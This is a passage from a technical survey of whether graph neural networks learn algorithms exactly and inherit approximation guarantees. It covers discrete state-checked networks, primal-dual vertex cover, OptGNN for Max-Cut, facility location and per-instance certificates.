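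Breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford need a different identifier for every vertex, so they are subject to the size limit mentioned in the previous section, which comes from the fixed length of the vectors. Message flooding, in which vertices pass on a message until all of them have it, needs no identifiers and has no such limit.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and averages the outputs of many separately trained copies. The researchers calculated that flooding can require thousands of copies even when the message length and maximum degree are both below 10, and it was the only algorithm they had the computing power to train. On all trees with seven vertices, accuracy reached 100% once they averaged enough copies. They also tested an idealised version of the network on complete graphs with 3 to 15 vertices. The full design was exact at every size tested, but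 without the rounding step its accuracy fell as the graphs grew.

In this proof, the network learns a program from the program's instructions. When people say that a network has learned an algorithm, they often mean that it worked the algorithm out from solved examples, which this network does not have to do.

### Networks that people can check state by state

Another approach is to inspect the trained network, which is feasible if it has few possible states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, designed networks in which each vertex and edge is always in one of a small, fixed set of states. In breadth-first search, for example, a vertex might be reached or unreached. In each round, a vertex receives a message from exactly one neighbour, which the network selects by its state. The network handles edge lengths and other numbers separately, with a few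 exact operations such as copying and adding, and uses them in this selection only to break ties.

These networks were trained on the individual steps of six algorithms, using graphs of at most 16 vertices. On test graphs with up to 1,600 vertices, they were right about every vertex in every graph. In breadth-first search on 1,600-vertex graphs, a standard network used for comparison was right about 98.5% of the vertices but got no graph completely right.

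Checking a finite list of cases can prove the networks correct, but perfect scores cannot. A vertex's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, so one can list every combination and compare the result with the algorithm's. With two vertex states and one message per state, there are only four combinations. One also has to go through a finite list of states to check that the network breaks ties by the numbers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this by hand for their trained networks and concluded that they follow the algorithms on graphs of any size.

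The method depends heavily on training with the algorithm's steps. Networks trained for breadth-first search on final answers alone never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. The best ones used their *k* states to record how many edges a vertex was from the start, and went wrong at distances greater than *k*. This fitted rule would score perfectly on any graph, however large, in which every vertex is within *k* edges of the start.

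Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest using as few states as possible. They argue that a network with only two vertex states and two edge states cannot store such a list of distances, and that a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs implies that it is right at every size. The sparsity theorem relies on a similar idea. In both cases, a finite test is conclusive because the network cannot represent a wrong rule that passes it.

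Testing only final results on small inputs cannot, in general, prove that a machine is right at every size, even if it has few states. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies small controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid, much as a person does long addition on squared paper. It proves that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a length for which agreement on every input up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible.

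They also constructed wrong controllers that are hard to detect. A correct controller for binary addition has 11 states. One with 14 states behaves identically on all numbers of up to three digits, the longest in training, but stops too early on some longer ones. Their networks with 22 and 33 dimensions were large enough to represent this wrong controller, yet most learned to add 5,000-digit numbers. Training therefore seems to favour the correct rule, although the wrong one fits the training data equally well.

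Papazov and colleagues then extracted controllers with a finite number of states from the trained networks and proved that the controllers are correct for inputs of every length. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires a further assumption, such as that no future run will leave the extracted states. Their tests supported this assumption, but they did not prove it.

### What an approximation algorithm would require

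*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* leaves approximation algorithms for hard problems to future work. The primal-dual algorithm for vertex cover shows why extending the work to such algorithms is difficult.

The algorithm's answers can change abruptly. On the earlier star with leaves of weight 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm switches to taking just the three leaves once the hub weighs more than 6, and the total weight of the cover drops from almost 9 to 6. A function with such a jump does not have bounded sensitivity to the weights, so the simple form of the covering theorem does not apply. A theorem would have to exclude weights close to a jump, or limit the total weight of the cover without specifying which vertices are in it.

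The algorithm also divides each vertex's remaining weight by its number of uncovered edges. Counting them requires a sum over neighbours, the operation that ruled out a finite cover on graphs of unlimited degree. The number of rounds can grow with the graph, while both theorems about Bellman–Ford fix it in advance. No fixed number of rounds can guarantee a constant approximation ratio for vertex cover on all graphs (see the previous section).

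The theorem of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues avoids these problems by limiting the degree and requiring exact execution. It should cover some approximation algorithms, such as the LOCAL algorithm for vertex cover that Coupette and Lenzen cite, which has an approximation ratio just above 2. If the weights fit into a fixed number of bits, a network could in principle learn to run this algorithm exactly on graphs of any size within the degree limit. However, the general theorem does not provide a convenient training set for each algorithm, and the network would probably need far more copies than message flooding does.

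Checking states one by one looks more practical, at least for the 2-approximation that picks edges and adds both ends to the cover. Suppose every edge has a different number, and each uncovered vertex chooses its lowest-numbered uncovered edge. If both ends choose the same edge, both join the cover. Each vertex chooses only one edge at a time, so the picked edges form a matching. Both ends of the lowest-numbered uncovered edge always choose it, so the process continues until every edge has an end in the cover. These steps need only a few states and a way to compare numbers, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design provides both. Checking every state change would then, together with the textbook proof, establish a ratio of at most 2 at every size. The primal-dual algorithm would also need subtraction and division, which their version does not include.

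All of these approaches start from a known algorithm and prove that the network carries it out. The full version of He and Vitercik's network finds lighter covers than its reference algorithm, so it cannot be a copy of that algorithm, and any guarantee for its covers would need a different kind of proof.

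## Does a network inherit the guarantee of the algorithm it matches?

An approximation guarantee can apply to a network's design, to its trained weights or to one of its answers. A design has the guarantee if some weights give solutions within the stated factor of OPT on every instance, but training may not find them. A guarantee for an answer covers only one solution to one instance. Most published theorems are about designs, but users need a guarantee for the trained network, or at least for the answer they use.

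### Prices and the factor of 2

The primal-dual algorithm for vertex cover, on which He and Vitercik trained their network, in effect keeps a running total of the charges it has placed on each edge. It adds a vertex to the cover when the totals for the vertex's edges sum to the vertex's weight. This sum never exceeds the weight.

An optimal cover contains at least one end of every edge, so adding up the prices around each of its vertices counts every edge at least once. The prices around a vertex add up to at most its weight, and the weights in the optimal cover add up to OPT, so the prices of all the edges add up to at most OPT. In the algorithm's own cover, the prices around each vertex add up to its weight. Adding up these weights counts each edge's price at most twice, so the cover weighs at most twice the sum of the prices, and therefore at most twice OPT.

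On the earlier star with a hub of weight 5.5 and leaves of weight 1, 2 and 3, the final prices are 1, 2 and 2.5, which add up to OPT, 5.5. The algorithm selects the hub and the two lighter leaves, for a total weight of 8.5, which is within the limit of 11.

### Weights that copy the algorithm

He and Vitercik prove that some setting of their network's weights reproduces the algorithm's answer and all its intermediate values. They write these weights down explicitly. The hardest operation is dividing a vertex's remaining weight *r* by its number of uncovered edges *d*, since the layers of a network mostly add numbers and multiply them by constants. The construction takes the logarithms of *r* and *d* as inputs, subtracts one from the other, and applies a standard non-linear function that equals $e^x - 1$ when *x* is at most 0. Adding 1 then gives

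$$e^{\ln r - \ln d} = \frac{r}{d}$$

This works only if *r* is at most *d*, because the function is different for positive inputs. For the hub of the star, *r*/*d* is 5.5/3 ≈ 1.83, but a network with these weights would compute 1 + ln 1.83 ≈ 1.61. Dividing all the vertex weights by the largest one solves the problem without changing the algorithm's choices. Eight layers are enough for one step, and the same layers work for graphs of every size. Only the number of times they are repeated grows, so the limits on networks of fixed depth do not apply.

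He and Vitercik conclude that the network inherits the algorithm's approximation ratio. This holds for hand-set weights that reproduce the algorithm, but one could run the algorithm itself instead. Training did not lead the full version of the network to equivalent weights, since its covers are lighter than the algorithm's. He and Vitercik acknowledge that their method may not preserve the worst-case guarantee in practice, but they consider good solutions to common cases more valuable because worst cases are often rare in real data.

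### A guarantee that needs more layers for larger instances

Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, prove a similar result for problems that ask for as many satisfied constraints as possible, such as Max-Cut and maximum satisfiability. Their network, OptGNN, builds on semidefinite programming. For Max-Cut, every vertex has a vector of length 1, and the aim is for the vectors at the two ends of each edge to point in opposite directions as far as possible. Gradient descent does this by subtracting a small multiple η of the neighbours' vectors from each vertex's own vector and rescaling the result to length 1. This is already a message-passing round. OptGNN replaces it with a learned version,

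$$v_i^{(t+1)} = \text{normalize}\Big(P_t\,v_i^{(t)} + Q_t \sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are tables of learned weights. If $P_t$ leaves vectors unchanged and $Q_t$ multiplies them by −η, this is exactly the gradient step. After the last round, random planes split the vertices into two groups, as in the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, and the best split becomes the answer.

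The claim of optimality in the title depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption about the difficulty of certain constraint problems. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case ratio for these problems than semidefinite programming.

The theorem's guarantee is for very large networks. Let Φ be the instance size, which for Max-Cut is four times the number of edges. To come within ε of the best semidefinite value, measured as a share of all edges, the theorem uses a network whose vectors have Φ entries and whose number of layers is proportional to Φ⁴/ε⁴. For 1,000 edges and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ layers, ignoring a constant factor. Doubling the number of edges multiplies the number of layers by 16. The main experiments used 8 or 16 layers and vectors with 4 to 64 entries. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a much smaller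 number of layers may be enough, but it does not cover the networks that Yau and colleagues trained. The step size η in the proof also depends on Φ, so the weights that carry the guarantee change with the instance size.

Yau and colleagues discuss this gap for their network, OptGNN. With short vectors, even finding the best vectors is NP-hard, and the weights adapt to the training data as in any other network. On random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, OptGNN left an average of 4.5 clauses unsatisfied, compared with 12.4 for a semidefinite solver and 0.9 for a single run of WalkSAT. Like He and Vitercik's full version, the trained network did better than the kind of method behind its guarantee, so it probably wasn't following that method.

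### How much error the guarantee survives

A trained network does not have to copy the primal-dual algorithm perfectly to have nearly the same guarantee. Suppose it returns a valid cover *C*, and let $y_e$ be the total price it has placed on edge *e*. Suppose also that the prices around every vertex it buys come to at least 1 − ε times the vertex's weight, and that the prices around any vertex come to at most 1 + δ times its weight. Dividing all the prices by 1 + δ makes them acceptable again, so their sum is at most (1 + δ) OPT. The earlier argument then gives

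$$w(C) \le \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\sum_{v \in C}\,\sum_{e \ni v} y_e \le \frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}\sum_e y_e \le \frac{2(1+\delta)}{1-\varepsilon}\,\text{OPT}$$

where $w(C)$ is the weight of the cover and the inner sum runs over the edges at *v*. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the factor is 2.04 instead of 2. The bound also does not depend on which vertices the network buys. A network may therefore choose differently from the algorithm wherever a decision is close, and so fail an output match, yet lose almost none of the guarantee.

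However, δ can grow with the graph. Suppose all weights are 1 and the network's price for every edge is 0.001 too high. In a 16-vertex graph, a vertex has at most 15 edges, so δ is at most 0.015 and the factor is 2.03. With the same network, the prices at a vertex with 1,000 edges can add up to 2 instead of 1, so δ is 1 and the factor is 4.

Real solutions can get worse in the same way. Take a star whose hub has weight 1 and whose *k* leaves each have weight 1/*k* + 0.001. The algorithm gives each edge a value of 1/*k*. These values add up to the hub's weight, so it returns the hub alone, which is optimal. If the network's values are too high by 0.001, each edge's value also matches the weight of its leaf, and the network returns the whole graph, with a total weight of 2 + 0.001*k*. The approximation ratio is 2.015 with 15 leaves and 3 with 1,000. Even with 15 leaves, the network returns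 16 vertices instead of one, but its ratio is far above 2 only on the larger star.

A network applies the same weights everywhere, so it makes the same error on edges with the same surroundings, such as all the edges of this star. These errors add up rather than cancel. If they were independent and had random signs, a thousand errors of 0.001 would typically add up to only about 0.03, which would keep the factor near 2.06.

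The bound can also be too pessimistic, since a single very light vertex can make δ large. The proof needs only the total overshoot around the vertices of an optimal cover, so a large relative error at a vertex of weight 0.001 does little harm. Selecting a heavy vertex when the dual values on its edges add up to less than its weight is much worse. If the graph is a single edge joining vertices of weight 1 and 0.01, and the network selects the heavier one, its cover weighs 100 times as much as the optimal cover.

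### Proving a bound from the weights

Measuring ε and δ on test graphs gives their values only for those graphs. Guaranteeing an approximation factor for every graph requires bounding ε and δ using the trained weights.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how well this works on a much simpler task. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They examined the weights and found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. This explanation let them prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

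| Proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the main parts of the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three cases. The bounds differ because the explanation leaves out parts of the weights that look like noise. A short proof cannot account for what these parts do on each input, so it must assume they have the worst possible effect. Gross and colleagues found that these assumed errors add up quickly across the parts of a network, even when the actual noise is small. The factor of 4 for vertices with 1,000 edges likewise comes from assuming that every error has the same sign.

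*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations, because more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. An approximation guarantee for graphs would be harder to prove in this way. A guarantee for vertex cover has to hold on infinitely many graphs without exception, whereas the transformers have a finite number of inputs and a few wrong answers lower their average accuracy only slightly. The unexplained parts of the network also affect the result again each time the network repeats its step.

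### Answers that are not covers

The bound on the primal-dual network also assumes that its answer is a cover. An answer that misses even one edge is invalid, however low its total weight. He and Vitercik complete their network's unfinished covers with a greedy rule, which they describe as adding the vertex with the highest remaining weight per uncovered edge. On a single edge between vertices of weight 1 and 0.01, this rule would choose the heavier vertex, again giving a ratio of 100. The repair makes every answer valid but has no constant-factor guarantee.

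Other repairs preserve the guarantee. One can continue the primal-dual algorithm from the network's dual values, raising the value of each uncovered edge until the values at one endpoint sum to at least that vertex's weight, then adding that vertex to the cover. Each added vertex then has its full weight matched by dual values, and the overshoot does not increase, so the factor of 2(1 + δ)/(1 − ε) still holds. If the network outputs no dual values, one can run any 2-approximation on the uncovered edges. An optimal cover of the whole graph also covers those edges, so this repair adds at most twice OPT to the weight of the network's answer.

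### Facility location: a guarantee before training

In *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks*, Qian, Morris and colleagues (2026) propose starting from weights that have a guarantee and improving them by training. The uniform facility location problem starts with a set of points and the distances between them. Opening a facility at a point adds 1 to the total cost, and each point without a facility adds its distance to the nearest one. The aim is to minimise the total cost.

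Their reference algorithm first computes a radius $r_x$ for each point *x*, defined by

$$\sum_{y:\,d(x,y) \le r_x} \big(r_x - d(x,y)\big) = 1$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the distance between *x* and *y*. An isolated point has radius 1. In a clump of *n* points at almost the same place, every radius is about 1/*n*. The algorithm opens a facility at each point independently, with probability $c \ln n \cdot r_x$ (or 1 if this is larger), where *c* is a constant of at least 2. Every point with no open facility closer than 1 then opens its own. The expected cost is at most of order log *n* times OPT.

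One facility is enough for the clump, so OPT is about 1. With *c* = 2 and 1,000 points, the algorithm opens about 14. The points decide independently, and if none opened, all 1,000 would then open their own, so the algorithm has to open several on average to make that unlikely. A deterministic message-passing network has to give every point in the clump the same probability. Qian and colleagues use this to prove that no such network can guarantee an expected cost below (ln *n*)/2 times OPT if it returns independent opening probabilities. They also describe a recursive algorithm that achieves a constant factor by leaving some points undecided and repeating the procedure on them, but the trained network guides the simple version.

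A message-passing network can run the simple algorithm with hand-set weights, but those weights depend on *n*. One weight is the factor *c* ln *n*, and the network measures radii in steps of 1/*n*. In a clump of 10,000 points, a network set for 1,000 would give every point a radius of 1/1,000 instead of 1/10,000. It would open about 138 facilities, compared with about 18 for a network set for 10,000.

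Training needs no optimal solutions because it minimises the expected cost, for which Qian and colleagues derive an exact formula. But this objective does not preserve the guarantee. In the experiments, the network predicted the opening probabilities directly, without the factor *c* ln *n*.

Even the classical algorithm lost its proven guarantee when Qian and colleagues tuned it. The proof requires *c* to be at least 2, but the values that worked best on their random point sets were between 0.32 and 0.56. With *c* = 0.56, there is a 2% chance that no facility opens in the clump of 1,000 points. The expected cost rises from about 14 to about 25 and grows roughly like *n*^0.44 instead of log *n*.

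The trained network performed very well on typical instances. The table gives average approximation ratios on random sets of 1,000 points. The last column gives the ratio for opening a facility at every point, which is 1,000 divided by the average optimal cost.

| Test set | Simple algorithm | Recursive algorithm | Trained network | Facility at every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 1.166 | 1.112 | 1.009 | 1.55 |
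| 5 dimensions | 1.091 | 1.073 | 1.003 | 1.29 |
| 10 dimensions | 1.069 | 1.064 | 1.002 | 1.23 |
| 10 dimensions, sparse | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.003 | 1.05 |
| 10 dimensions, dense | 1.112 | 1.110 | 1.003 | 1.50 |

Even the worst valid solution on the sparse set is within 5% of the optimum, so results there are little evidence of whether the network learned to place facilities well. The results on the other sets clearly show that it did.

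The ratio hardly changed on larger instances. In two dimensions it rose from 1.009 at 1,000 points to 1.012 at 10,000, and in ten dimensions from 1.002 to 1.003. But the average degree stayed nearly constant in these tests. The degree of a point is the number of other points within distance 1. When Qian and colleagues kept the size at 1,000 and raised the average degree instead, the two-dimensional network's ratio rose from 1.009 at the training degree of about 7 to 1.026 at degree 12 and 1.124 at degree 17. They attribute the decline in performance to the unfamiliar neighbourhoods in denser graphs. A network trained on average degrees from 5 to 15 did much better, with ratios of 1.008 at degree 17 and 1.020 at degree 27. More varied training widened the range of graphs on which the network works, but these degrees are still far below the 999 that each point has when 1,000 points all lie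 within distance 1 of each other.

Qian and colleagues prove their guarantee for one size at a time. For each *n*, there are a network, a finite training set and a penalty for which a low enough loss brings every opening probability within a chosen tolerance of the algorithm's, on all instances with *n* points. Their conclusion calls this provable transfer to arbitrarily larger graphs, which is more than the theorem shows. With *c* = 2, the algorithm's probability is 0.0138 in a clump of 1,000 points, so a tolerance of 0.001 is harmless. In a clump of 20,000 points the correct probability is just under 0.001, so a network within the same tolerance could return 0 everywhere, and all 20,000 points would then open a facility.

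### Certificates for single answers

On road maps of four cities, with between 114,000 and 569,000 junctions, the trained facility location network found solutions 21% to 27% cheaper than the best classical algorithm in the comparison. The exact solver had not finished after 24 hours, so nobody knows how far these solutions are from the optimum. The guarantee would not have helped even with the original weights, because the road lengths can violate the triangle inequality, which the proof needs. (It requires that a direct route is never longer than a detour.)

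A certificate can settle such questions for one instance at a time, and for vertex cover the prices provide one. If the prices on the edges at each vertex add up to at most the vertex's weight, the sum of all the prices is a lower bound on OPT, however they were chosen. On the star with the hub of weight 5.5, this bound is 5.5, so the cover of weight 8.5 has a ratio of at most 1.55. If a network's prices exceed the weight at some vertex, dividing every price by the largest ratio of price total to weight at any vertex restores the condition. This takes one pass over the graph and requires no knowledge of how the network works.

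Yau and colleagues derive certificates from OptGNN's vectors in a similar way. For Max-Cut the method amounts to the following. Let *A* be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of adjacent vertices and 0 elsewhere, and let $x_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on the group of vertex *i*. In a graph with *m* edges, the split cuts $m/2 - \frac{1}{4}x^TAx$ of them. Now choose any numbers $D_1, \dots, D_n$ and add them to the diagonal of *A*. This raises $x^TAx$ by exactly their sum, because every $x_i^2$ is 1. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix, the new value is at least λ*n*. Every split therefore cuts at most

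$$\frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\Big(\sum_i D_i - n\lambda\Big)$$

edges. Yau and colleagues use the network's vectors only to choose the numbers, in effect setting $D_i$ to the length of the sum of the neighbours' vectors. If the vectors are optimal, the bound equals the semidefinite optimum. If they are poor, it is looser but still valid.

In a triangle, for example, the best split cuts two of the three edges. The optimal vectors are 120 degrees apart, so each $D_i$ is 1, λ is 0 and the bound is 2.25. Suppose a network instead gives two vertices the same vector and the third its opposite. The $D_i$ are then 0, 0 and 2, λ is −1 and the bound is 2.75. A split cuts a whole number of edges, so both bounds prove that two is the maximum.

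Yau and colleagues tested this with a ten-layer network on random graphs of 100 vertices. Its bounds were about 20 edges higher than a semidefinite solver's, but took 0.02 seconds to compute instead of 0.5. The gap is around 3% of the largest cut if the graphs have 1,000 edges, as the paper states, or 5% if they have about 500, as the edge probability of 0.1 in its appendix implies. The bounds are useful certificates, but the test graphs were small and came from the same distribution as the training graphs.

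A good answer can still have a weak certificate. If all weights are 1, valid prices add up to at most half the number of vertices. In a random graph with 1,000 vertices and edge probability 1/2, the smallest cover has about 985 vertices, but prices give a lower bound of at most 500. Even an optimal cover would therefore get a certified ratio of about 1.97, hardly better than the general guarantee of 2.

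### Running the classical algorithm as well

The simplest way to guarantee a factor of 2 for vertex cover is to run the primal-dual algorithm alongside the network and return the lighter valid cover, which is never heavier than the algorithm's. He and Vitercik report average times of 0.20 seconds for the algorithm and 0.02 for the network on graphs with 500 vertices, so running both takes only about 10% longer than running the algorithm alone. The network helps only when its cover is lighter than the algorithm's, so a network that copied the algorithm perfectly would be useless here.

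The same approach works for facility location. The formula for expected cost applies to any opening probabilities, so one can compute it on the given instance for both the trained network's probabilities and the original algorithm's, then use the set with the lower expected cost. With *c* at least 2, this restores the guarantee of order log *n*. As Qian and colleagues note, research on algorithms with predictions has a similar aim, which is to find methods that do well when a learned prediction is good and still have a worst-case bound when it is bad.

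If time allows, one can also give the network's answer to an exact solver as a starting point. He and Vitercik did this using Gurobi, with a limit of one hour per graph. In the runs that reached a proven optimum, the network's covers reduced the average time from 79 to 73 seconds on graphs with 500 vertices, from 231 to 210 on 600, and from 299 to 293 on 750. The last two differences are similar to or smaller than the variation between repetitions. The speedup is therefore modest, but a bad starting cover would only slow the solver down, because the solver still has to prove that its final answer is optimal.
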